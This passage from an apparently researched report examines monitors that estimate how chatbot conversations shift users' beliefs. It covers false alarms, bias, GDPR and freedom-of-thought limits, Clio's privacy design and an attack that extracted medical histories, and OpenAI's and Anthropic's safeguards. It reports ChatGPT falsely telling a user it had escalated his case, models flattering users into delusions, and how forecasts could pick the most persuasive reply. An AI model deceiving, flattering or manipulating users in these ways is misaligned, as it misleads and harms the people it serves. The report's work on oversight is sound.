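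Fiction and role-play also cause false alarms. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 conversations that users of the companion chatbot Replika had posted on Reddit. In one harmless conversation, the user and the chatbot act out a scene in which a man drags the user away to be sacrificed. Some models classified it as physical aggression. The models wrongly flagged between 3 percent (a small Qwen model) and 90 percent (Mistral Medium 3) of the 465 harmless conversations. GPT-5.4 flagged 26 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23 percent.

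These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary conversations, because Ren and colleagues included only conversations that at least four of these 20 models had flagged as unsafe in an initial screening. They better indicate how hard it is to clear someone after an initial flag. Manipulation was the hardest category. For each of the 20 models, more than a fifth of the conversations it labelled as manipulation were something else.

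Even a careful classifier can make odd mistakes of this kind. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who treated Claude as an authority over them. Some conversations their classifier rated as severe contained the phrase "Problem solved, my master" in code. It also flagged users who had told Claude to call *them* "Master", which is the reverse of what it was meant to find.

### When the judges disagree

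Counting false alarms requires someone to decide which flags are false, and experts often disagree. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was desirable.

If two clinicians are equally accurate and err independently, a 75 percent agreement rate means each is right about 85 percent of the time, since 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75. Such a clinician would wrongly label about 150 out of 1,000 harmless responses as harmful, so a company could not use those labels to confirm that its monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. However, OpenAI's cases were difficult, and clinicians would agree much more often about ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe.

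More training does not always make raters agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about responses on attention deficit disorder.

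Much of the disagreement came from the psychiatrists applying different standards. One gave a high score for respecting boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 on that measure. Another was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to be a therapist and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. The same monitor could therefore seem accurate to one expert and badly wrong to another, and averaging their scores would produce a standard that neither holds.

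Clinicians agree more when the questions are specific. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, gave trained clinicians a 30-item form that covered, for example, whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their agreement across 90 simulated conversations was 0.77. But in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which also used detailed criteria, three clinicians reached only 0.55. Even after practice sessions, they disagreed about when a criterion applied.

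Bad labels can also make a monitor look worse than it is. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviewed a sample of its safety classifier's apparent false alarms and considered many of them defensible.

An effect-based monitor avoids part of this problem because the user's own ratings show how far a belief moved, so experts don't have to judge that. They would still have to decide whether the change was harmful, and they would probably agree more about a wrong medicine dose than about whether a colleague is in love with the user.

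### What each remedy costs

A company can reduce false alarms in several ways, but each makes the monitor miss more harmful conversations. The table starts with a million conversations and the monitor with 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate. The assumptions for the remedies are invented.

| Remedy | Assumption | Harmful conversations found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
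| None | | 761 | 9,992 | 7% | 99% |
| Higher threshold | False-positive rate falls to 0.1%, recall to 60% | 462 | 999 | 32% | 60% |
| Second check of every flag | The reviewer is right 85% of the time | 647 | 1,499 | 30% | 84% |
| Flag only if the user's previous conversation also looked harmful | Half of harmful conversations follow another one | about 380 | about 100 | 79% | 50% |
| Use forecasts only for totals | Nobody receives an individual flag | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |

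The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold for a flag. Stamatis and colleagues ran their AI judge four times on each conversation. They flagged a conversation after one positive result in September 2025, but required three in December. Clinicians checked the flagged conversations that a separate safety classifier had missed, and confirmed 45 of 276 (16 percent) in September and 35 of 68 (51 percent) in December. Each month's sample contained 10,000 conversations, so the drop from 45 to 35 confirmed cases gives a rough idea of the recall lost, although the users may also have differed between the two months.

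The tradeoff between precision and recall is worse for a weak forecast. In the bell-curve calculation, flagging the top 1 percent of forecasts instead of the top 5 percent raises precision from 22 to 32 percent but lowers recall from 22 to about 6 percent.

A second check keeps more of the harmful cases, but someone has to review all 10,753 flags. The table also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. If the monitor wrongly flags a story about a kidnapping, another language model may well do the same, so a second model could remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests. A human might do better if the question is clear. The clinicians who checked the Ash conversations agreed 97 percent of the time on whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

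Waiting for evidence from several conversations suits harms that build up over time, and Sharma and colleagues recommend studying transcripts across sessions for that reason. But waiting delays the alarm and misses harm done in a single conversation. The company also has to limit how far back it looks, because false flags accumulate. With a 1 percent false-positive rate, a harmless user who has 100 conversations has a 26 percent chance of at least two false flags, even if the mistakes are independent. Often they won't be, because a novelist, for example, may work on the same violent book every day and be flagged repeatedly for it.

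Using forecasts only for totals avoids false accusations but helps no individual user. The company also has to correct the totals, since the 10,753 flags would overstate the 769 harmful conversations fourteenfold. The correction is:

estimated base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

With the figures above, this gives (0.010753 − 0.01) ÷ (0.99 − 0.01) ≈ 0.00077, or 1 in 1,300. But if the company assumes a false-positive rate of 1 percent when the true rate is 1.1 percent, it will estimate about 1,790 harmful conversations instead of 769. Comparing two versions of an assistant is more reliable, because the error largely cancels if the false-positive rate is the same for both.

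A company could also monitor only the topics where harm is most common. In Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the base rate is about 8 percent, so about 90 percent of flags would be correct for the monitor with 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate. But the 8 percent includes milder cases and kinds of distortion other than false beliefs, and the monitor would miss the retired engineer, who was talking about physics.

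### Would the errors fall evenly?

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 5 percent of conversations come from a minority group. The monitor wrongly flags 2 percent of that group's harmless conversations and 1 percent of everyone else's. The overall rate is 1.05 percent, close to the majority's rate, but the minority receives nearly twice its share of the false alarms.

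Models that detect emotion in text have shown gaps of this size. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, found that some models wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in African American Vernacular English as in general American English. For one popular model, the rate rose from 25 to 60 percent. A monitor that used the emotion in people's messages to judge how firmly they held a belief could make the same mistake.

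Some groups may also get less protection. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) gave three AI models the same questions related to eating disorders, with descriptions of different users. The models answered women more safely than men, and White users more safely than Black or Asian users, though the differences were fairly small. The study tested chatbots' replies, but a monitor built on a similar model might also overlook danger to users who don't fit the patterns it associates with vulnerability.

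*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that excessive flagging and missed harm tend to affect the same communities, because both happen when a system judges unfamiliar language by its surface features. If so, changing the threshold for a group can't solve both problems. Raising it would reduce false alarms but leave the group less protected, and lowering it would do the opposite. The developer would need better data on how people in that group write.

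A test of how 11 language models would handle police calls gives indirect evidence about religious users. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) reports that nine of the models responded more forcefully in English when a person who had left a bag near a subway appeared to be Muslim. When the person was loitering near a monument, the same cue made some models respond less forcefully. A test that averaged the two situations could miss both biases.

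Belief forecasts may be especially prone to false alarms about people with unusual views. The language models that Pohl and colleagues tested predicted extreme starting opinions too rarely. A monitor with that bias would often flag a long-held extreme view as a sudden change, as with the man who doubts the moon landings. It might also flag a devout user who mentions near the end of a conversation that God answers her prayers.

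PUPPET is a weak basis for ruling out such errors, because its participants all lived in the US or the UK and about 75 percent of them were White. Before using a forecast to flag anyone, a developer should collect belief ratings from enough people in each group to compare false-positive rates. If the false-positive rate were 1 percent, 1,000 harmless conversations would produce about ten false alarms, so reliably detecting that one group's rate was double another's would take a few thousand conversations per group. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it would take about ten times as many.

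## What would the monitor need to know about users?

A monitor with information about what each user already believes would raise fewer false alarms. But the company would then hold that information, including beliefs users never told it about.

### What a forecast could draw on

| Source | What it adds to the forecast | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Most of the evidence about how the user is reacting | Whatever the user wrote, and what the system infers from it |
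| Earlier conversations | Whether the belief is new, and whether certainty has been building for weeks | Unrelated matters, such as health, family and work |
| A profile of age, income, personality and values | Very little in PUPPET | Personal traits in a form that is easy to search |
| Questions put to the user | The starting belief itself | An explicit statement of belief, though the user can refuse to answer |

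A user's starting belief is the hardest thing to learn without asking. A monitor could assume that each user holds the average view on a statement. In PUPPET, Shen and colleagues found that which statement people rated accounted for 23.1 percent of the variation in their starting ratings. The other 76.9 percent was variation among people rating the same statement. Suppose, for illustration, that ratings have a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing the average for each statement would then leave a typical error of about 25 points (28 × √0.769), which is larger than the average belief shift the monitor is trying to forecast.

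Earlier conversations could reduce this error, although PUPPET could not test this because each participant had only one conversation. Asking users about their beliefs is more accurate and more open, since they know what the company is learning. But a monitor can't ask about every belief that might change, and repeated questions can change people's answers.

### What is new about the intrusion

An effect-based monitor reads the same conversation as a content-based monitor, so the reading is not a new intrusion, but the two produce different records. After the retired engineer's conversation, a content-based monitor might record "no violation", while an effect-based monitor would record that his belief in his own theory will probably rise from 15 to 80 out of 100.

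If the company kept such estimates, a hundred conversations with a user could produce a list of his likely views on God, vaccines and his marriage. The company could also calculate how much his views usually shift when the assistant agrees with him. He may never have stated some of these views, and he probably doesn't know how easily they shift.

A monitor doesn't have to keep this list. It could make its forecast, decide whether to raise a flag, and then delete the numbers. Some ways of reducing false alarms require storing data between conversations, but the amount can be very small. To flag people only after two suspicious conversations in a row, a company only needs to store whether each user's last conversation was suspicious, not what the belief was.

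### Does European law treat a forecast as sensitive data?

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there, so American AI companies have to follow it for their European users.

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 prohibits processing data "revealing" political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, and data concerning health. A forecast that a user will lose her faith concerns a religious belief. The engineer's view of relativity is probably not a philosophical belief in the legal sense, but a note that he seems delusional would concern his mental health.

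A company that only guessed these things may still be processing sensitive data. In August 2022 the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled on a similar question. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online. A declaration could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing such a name counts as processing sensitive data, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

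The ruling directly concerns publication and sexual orientation, but the court's reasoning extends to information that someone can reach by "comparison or deduction", which fairly describes a belief forecast. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the judgment also covers inferred political views and religious beliefs. Brooks, of the law firm Fieldfisher, writes that in a later case about an online pharmacy, the court held that data indirectly revealing someone's health are health data even if the organisation did not intend to process any.

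A forecast of a user's beliefs is less certain than a deduction from a partner's name, so a company could argue that the forecast is too rough to reveal anything. That argument would be hard to defend if the company also considered the forecast good enough to act on.

The pharmacy case is also relevant to content-based monitors, which process sensitive text because people tell assistants about their faith and their illnesses. An effect-based monitor is harder to defend because it infers beliefs on purpose.

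### What the company would have to do

For ordinary personal data, a company can often rely on a "legitimate interest", such as keeping its service safe, if the user's rights don't outweigh it. Article 9 of the GDPR doesn't include legitimate interest among its exceptions for sensitive data. One exception allows processing to protect someone's vital interests, but only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent, which would rarely be true of someone typing to a chatbot. Another covers data that people have manifestly made public, which excludes private chats. The two most plausible exceptions are the user's explicit consent and a specific law passed for reasons of substantial public interest.

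Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if a company makes it a condition of a service that doesn't need the data. Users must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. The engineer could agree to monitoring in January and withdraw in March, once he was sure of his theory.

Forecasting a belief would almost certainly count as profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their interests or behaviour. Several duties follow:

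- The company must tell users why it is processing their data, and give them a copy on request. The engineer could ask for his forecasts.
- It must collect no more than it needs and keep the data no longer than necessary. Since profiles barely improved the PUPPET forecasts, collecting a profile for this purpose would be hard to justify.
- It must take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. With belief forecasts, the company usually has no rating to show which ones are wrong.
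- If it relies on legitimate interest, users can object, and it must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

Article 22 also gives users the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Adding a note of caution to the next reply would probably not qualify, but closing an account might. Explicit consent is one of several exceptions, but if the decision uses sensitive data, the company again needs either explicit consent or a law in the substantial public interest. When a company relies on consent or a contract, the user can demand that a human step in. Human review protects the engineer from a bad forecast, but the reviewer may have to read his private conversation.

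These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data but wants to let companies use some sensitive data to train AI, with safeguards. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an earlier Council draft had dropped the proposed changes to Article 22.

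noyb's *AI*, a statement by a privacy campaign group, criticises the Council for presuming that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI". If noyb is right, the change would make it easier to run a monitor on ordinary data. It would not by itself remove the need for an exception under Article 9. When White wrote, the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, so negotiations on a final text could not begin.

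A company could reduce the legal problem by not forecasting beliefs about religion or politics. On contested questions, it could use the reversal test for flattery instead. The reversed copy of the conversation would still contain most of what the user wrote, but the company wouldn't need to estimate what the user believes.

### Freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects freedom of thought. *Freedom of thought* (2021), by Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, considers four proposed attributes of this right: freedom not to disclose one's thoughts, freedom from punishment for them, freedom from their "impermissible alteration", and an environment that enables free thought.

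The first two support the case against forecasting. Suppose a man asks an assistant when the gospels were written, and the monitor infers that he is losing his faith. He has not disclosed that, perhaps not even to himself. If the company then restricts his account, it is in effect penalising him for a thought.

A forecast with a correlation of 0.46 is nowhere near mind-reading, as a defender could point out, but its inaccuracy makes the second problem worse because the man could lose access over a thought he never had.

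The other two attributes support the case for forecasting. An assistant that flatters the engineer into a delusion may be altering his thoughts in the way the right forbids. He is unlikely to notice, and the company may not notice unless it measures the effect. On this view, a company that refuses to examine its influence on users leaves their freedom of thought unprotected.

*Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum*, a 2022 policy brief, distinguishes the outer side of these rights, which concerns thoughts that people express, from the inner side, or "forum internum". It argues that the inner side needs its own framework of protection. Conversations with assistants are hard to classify because the user has put some thoughts into words, but privately, and often while still working out what to think.

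Both arguments are strong, and they are easier to reconcile for a whole service than for one person. In the Lithuanian case, the CJEU required limits on data protection to be strictly necessary, and they aren't if a less intrusive method would work just as well. If a new model is making people more confident in false theories, totals across users could reveal it, and the company could fix the model for everyone without making forecasts about named people. But totals can't help the engineer tonight, so individual forecasts are justifiable only if acting on them really helps people like him.

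The treaty binds governments, not companies, so it would mostly affect a monitor through national laws. ODIHR (2026), the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, calls for mandatory human rights impact assessments throughout the life of an AI system. In such an assessment, a company might have to show that totals across users would not be enough for the monitor.

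### How Clio produces totals

Anthropic has a system for studying conversations in bulk without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio* (2024), describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and extracts a few attributes, such as the topic, leaving out private details.
2. Clio converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
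3. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A final model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

"Private" includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people. Analysts can also see how each cluster scores on Anthropic's safety classifiers. A belief forecast could be added to these scores, and analysts might then learn that the forecast shift in belief averaged 25 points in conversations about homemade theories of physics.

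In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so cost would not be an obstacle.

Clio's minimum cluster size can hide rare harms. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations, as *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives as an example. If 1 in 1,300 conversations is severe, 100,000 conversations would contain about 77 severe ones. If these were sorted by false belief into four equal clusters, each would have about 19 conversations, and Clio would discard all four. With a million conversations, each cluster would have about 192, and Clio would keep all four.

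Clio was designed to report on usage in aggregate, but it can also lead to action against individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam, a use few people would object to.

### How private are the totals?

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio that contained artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones on other subjects. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65 percent of the target conversations, and the histories they extracted were almost always correct. The automated privacy check missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer conversations when the dataset was larger.

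Anthropic told Annamalai and colleagues that it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. An external audit for the pilot failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers with the access their study had assumed. They did not attack the live system, so their 65 percent figure does not estimate how exposed real users are. But a leaked cluster about changing beliefs could reveal someone's religion or politics as easily as a medical cluster reveals a disease.

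Some similar systems have a formal guarantee, which Clio lacks because such guarantees are hard to apply to written summaries. The best-known is differential privacy, which limits how much one conversation can affect what the system publishes. For every possible output:

Pr(output with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × Pr(output without it)

A smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy. For a simple count, a company can meet this condition by adding random noise with an average size of 1 ÷ *ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, a count of 769 severe conversations in a million would be off by about 10, which hardly matters. To protect a person who had 100 conversations, the noise must be 100 times larger, so the company would need a much bigger sample for the count to be useful.

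The same noise makes individual flags useless. The true count for one conversation is either 0 or 1, so an error of 10 makes it impossible to tell which. Differential privacy can protect published totals, but not a flag that company staff can see.

### Designs that allow live flags

One option is for a belief monitor to keep a note that the engineer's certainty had risen in three sessions, then delete it after a week. OpenAI already keeps brief summaries of earlier warning signs for a limited time, for use only in serious safety cases. A company using such a monitor would still hold a sensitive inference about the engineer during that week, and it would have to resist keeping notes longer to catch slower changes.

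Another option is to run the forecaster on the user's phone or computer. The device could warn the user directly, and the company would never receive the forecast. The conversation would still go to the company's servers for the assistant to answer. The forecasts might also be worse, because even Llama 3.1 70B, which did reasonably well in PUPPET, needs far more memory than an ordinary phone has. The company couldn't easily check the warnings, and a user could switch them off.

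A company could instead recruit a panel of users who agree to rate their beliefs and let researchers study their conversations. This provides the real ratings that every other design lacks, and explicit consent addresses Article 9. Panel members could also receive live flags. But the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, since the most private or suspicious users might never join. Even PUPPET's participants, 72 percent of whom used AI frequently or daily, were wary of sharing personal information with it.

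Synthetic users avoid the problem of consent because no real people are involved. Scripted messages are enough for some audits, but not for tests of belief change, because current models simulate that change poorly.

| Design | Live flags? | Totals? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | No | Yes | No formal guarantee, and it can drop rare harms |
| Short-lived notes | Yes | Yes, if the company counts them | The company briefly holds sensitive inferences |
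| Forecasts on the device | Yes, for the user | Only if devices report back | Smaller models, and users can switch them off |
| Consenting panel | Only for members | Yes | Volunteers may be unusual |
| Synthetic users | No | Yes | Simulated people don't change their minds realistically |

A sensible combination would use a panel to measure the forecasts' accuracy, Clio or a system with formal guarantees to monitor the whole service, and short-lived notes only for the few harms serious enough to need flagging in real time.

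### Using the forecast to persuade

A system that forecasts belief shift can also help an assistant cause it. The assistant would write eight possible replies, forecast the user's final belief after each, and send the reply with the largest forecast shift. A protective system could run the same procedure and avoid that reply, much as Picano and Niyato's planner uses forecasts to prevent dependence.

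A rough calculation shows what a persuader might gain. If forecasts and true effects follow bell curves, the expected gain over a randomly chosen reply is:

gain = *r* × *s* × *m*

Here *r* is the correlation between forecasts and true effects, *s* is how much the true effects of the candidate replies vary, and *m* is how many standard deviations the best candidate is above average. For eight candidates, *m* is about 1.42. If *r* is 0.46 and *s* is 5 points (an invented figure), the gain is 0.46 × 5 × 1.42 ≈ 3.3 points per reply.

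The true gain could be much smaller. PUPPET's correlation is calculated across different people, and some of it may come from differences in their starting beliefs. Those differences don't help with choosing between replies to the same person, and PUPPET didn't test that choice.

Evidence on tailored persuasion is also mixed. Shen and colleagues cite research in which matching adverts to people's psychological traits made them more persuasive, and other research in which tailoring added little to political messages that were already persuasive. They also cite an experiment in which a hidden aim alone moved people towards harmful choices almost as effectively as explicit psychological tactics. A manipulative company might therefore not need a forecaster. It could also learn what persuades people by testing messages on its users and counting purchases.

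A record of which users are easily influenced may be more dangerous than the forecaster, because an advertiser or a political campaign could use it to choose whom to target. The GDPR offers some protection by barring companies from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, and by giving users an unconditional right to stop profiling for direct marketing. Both rules are easier to enforce if the company never creates the record. A company could also limit the forecaster's output, for example to a single yes or no at the end of a conversation. That is enough to raise a flag, but far less useful for choosing among eight replies than a score for each.

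### Would people speak less freely?

Someone who knows that a system is estimating her opinions may avoid asking about abortion, her doubts about her religion or a rumour she half believes. She would then lose the benefit of a good answer, and people with unusual views might have the most reason to keep quiet. Users who censor themselves are also harder for the monitor to forecast.

Shaheed's report raises this possibility, warning that violating freedom of thought could have a chilling effect on expression, according to a summary by İnanç Özgürlüğü Girişimi, a freedom-of-belief initiative. This warning doesn't measure the effect. The wariness of PUPPET's participants is only weak evidence, since they were wary of sharing personal information in general and took part anyway.

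A company could not avoid the effect by keeping the monitor secret, because the GDPR requires it to tell users what it does with their data. But it could measure the effect by telling a random half of a group of volunteers that the assistant's maker estimates how conversations change their opinions, then comparing what the two halves ask about. If 10 percent of conversations normally touch on religion, politics or health, detecting a fall to 8 percent would take about 3,300 volunteers per group, with one conversation each. A third group could be told something narrower, for example that the company checks only for dangerous mistakes about medicines and never estimates political or religious views. If that group raised those topics as often as the people who were told nothing, a narrow monitor would have a clear advantage over a general one.

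## What do companies and laws already look for?

At first, OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations people were having with ChatGPT. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

Allan Brooks encountered this gap when he tried to report that ChatGPT had misled him for weeks. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review and that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag. Adler lists both claims among the chatbot's false promises.

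Since then, companies have added monitors to detect users in danger, and governments have started to ban some effects that chatbots have on people. Neither has led to regular measurement of those effects.

### OpenAI's three categories

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often three kinds of warning sign appeared in ChatGPT conversations:

| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
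|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possibly heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure is broader. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates had stayed the same, about 630,000 users a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million heightened attachment. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice.

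These figures measure users' states, whatever the cause. Of the three states, attachment is the closest to an effect of ChatGPT, because OpenAI looks for attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and ChatGPT has probably contributed to that. But someone who withdrew from his friends years before he started using ChatGPT could show much the same signs.

OpenAI also checks how ChatGPT responds to these users by comparing its replies with detailed guides to good and bad behaviour. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an updated version of GPT-5 followed the guides 92 percent of the time, up from 27 percent for the previous version. OpenAI estimates that bad replies in real mental health conversations fell by 65 percent. These checks assess what the replies say, so they don't show whether the better replies left anyone less deluded.

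Both kinds of check could miss the retired engineer. OpenAI's guide does cover isolated delusions, but the company started with psychosis and mania. It has also told its models not to affirm ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental or emotional distress. The engineer has a theory about light, but he is cheerful, so he isn't obviously covered by that instruction.

### Rerouting, safety summaries and Trusted Contact

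OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By October 2025, the company was rerouting conversations it detected as sensitive to models it considered safer. A pleasant exchange about physics would probably stay with the original model, because only sensitive conversations trigger the switch.

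OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 to handle warning signs that may matter only in a later conversation. A model trained for the task writes a short factual note, which ChatGPT can use later if a serious concern arises. For example, a question about medicine doses might look ordinary unless ChatGPT knows that the same person talked about suicide two days earlier.

OpenAI tested this update on simulated high-risk conversations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 60 to 90 percent or from 20 to 30 percent. Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out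 of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more, because a false summary could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in later conversations.

OpenAI limits the summaries to self-harm and harm to others. It says it may also explore biology and cybersecurity, but it does not list false beliefs among these areas.

Trusted Contact is a feature that can alert someone outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

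1. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message with no details of the chat.

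ChatGPT's new crisis feature only helps people who set it up in advance. Chatterjee reports that someone in crisis may struggle to set it up (*NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, 2026).

Human review is also hard to expand. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. A belief monitor could easily raise more false alarms than such a team could check.

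### The closest thing to an effect-based monitor

OpenAI's alignment blog describes a practice that comes closer, in which AI judges review millions of conversations in several languages for faults in the model's behaviour. For each fault, the judge explains what went wrong, quotes the evidence and describes the perceived impact on the user. Users had complained about some of the faults. Others showed only in a subtle change of tone, and some were apparently imperceptible to people.

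Most of these faults would also break OpenAI's written rules for its models. But OpenAI argues that looking at effects on users could reveal problems where the rules are less specific. This is one of the main arguments for effect-based monitoring.

The judge infers "perceived impact" from the conversation, without a rating from the user or a baseline, so the result falls short of a forecast of belief shift. The judge might correctly detect that a user sounds annoyed by a bad answer, but miss the problem in the engineer's conversation because he sounds delighted. Belief ratings from a panel of consenting users could show how often it misses such problems.

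### What Anthropic monitors

Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. If it finds either, the site shows a banner with helplines for the user's country. The classifier therefore monitors both the user's state (suicidal thoughts) and content (fiction). If the novelist wrote a suicide scene, she would probably see the banner too. That false alarm would do her very little harm, so Anthropic can use a broad trigger.

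Another classifier flags users who say they are under 18 so Anthropic can review their accounts. This flag also describes the user rather than anything Claude has done to them.

In the same late-2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic says it tests its models for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions, but it describes no live classifier for users who are becoming deluded. In one test, a Claude model plays a user over dozens of exchanges and another model grades the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouraging delusions.

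A second test was less reassuring. Anthropic had the newer models continue real conversations in which an older Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent. Some of the conversations may not have needed correcting, because Anthropic did not select only those with bad replies. Anthropic also says it had trained Haiku to push back more, sometimes to a degree users might find excessive. Even so, a model that rarely starts flattering people may be poor at stopping once flattery has begun, which is when a live monitor would be most useful.

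The table sorts these practices by what triggers them:

| Practice | What triggers it | Kind of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blocking of replies | A reply goes against the model's safety training | Content |
| OpenAI's rerouting | Signs of distress or another sensitive subject | Mostly user state |
| OpenAI's safety summaries | Earlier signs of danger to the user or others | User state |
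| Trusted Contact | Serious talk of self-harm | User state |
| OpenAI's AI judges | A fault in the model's behaviour, with its perceived impact | Content, partly effect |
| Anthropic's helpline banner | Possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction about suicide | User state and content |
| Anthropic's sycophancy tests | A model's replies to a simulated user | Content, before release |

### China's rules for human-like AI

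In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally, such as companion chatbots. Article 11 would have required providers to assess every user's emotions and dependence on the service, while protecting users' privacy, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction.

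Five government agencies issued the final measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. A full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) makes it possible to compare the two texts article by article:

| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing users | Assess their emotions and dependence | Identify the safety risks they face |
| A user who talks explicitly of suicide | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
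| Flattery | No specific rule | No excessive catering to users that makes them emotionally dependent or addicted and damages their real relationships |
| Manipulation | No steering users into unreasonable decisions through algorithms, misleading information or emotional traps | No steering users into unreasonable decisions through psychological manipulation or similar means, to the harm of their rights |
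| Training AI on users' conversations | Separate consent for all conversation data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |

The first two changes remove the most intrusive duties. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) had called the human takeover logistically complicated and cited the scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse.

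Providers still have to look for dependence. Article 10 requires them to be able to warn users about it. Under Article 18, if they find signs of excessive dependence or addiction, they must show a prominent reminder that the user is talking to an AI. They must also remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. A provider can meet both reminder duties by monitoring the user's state and timing continuous use.

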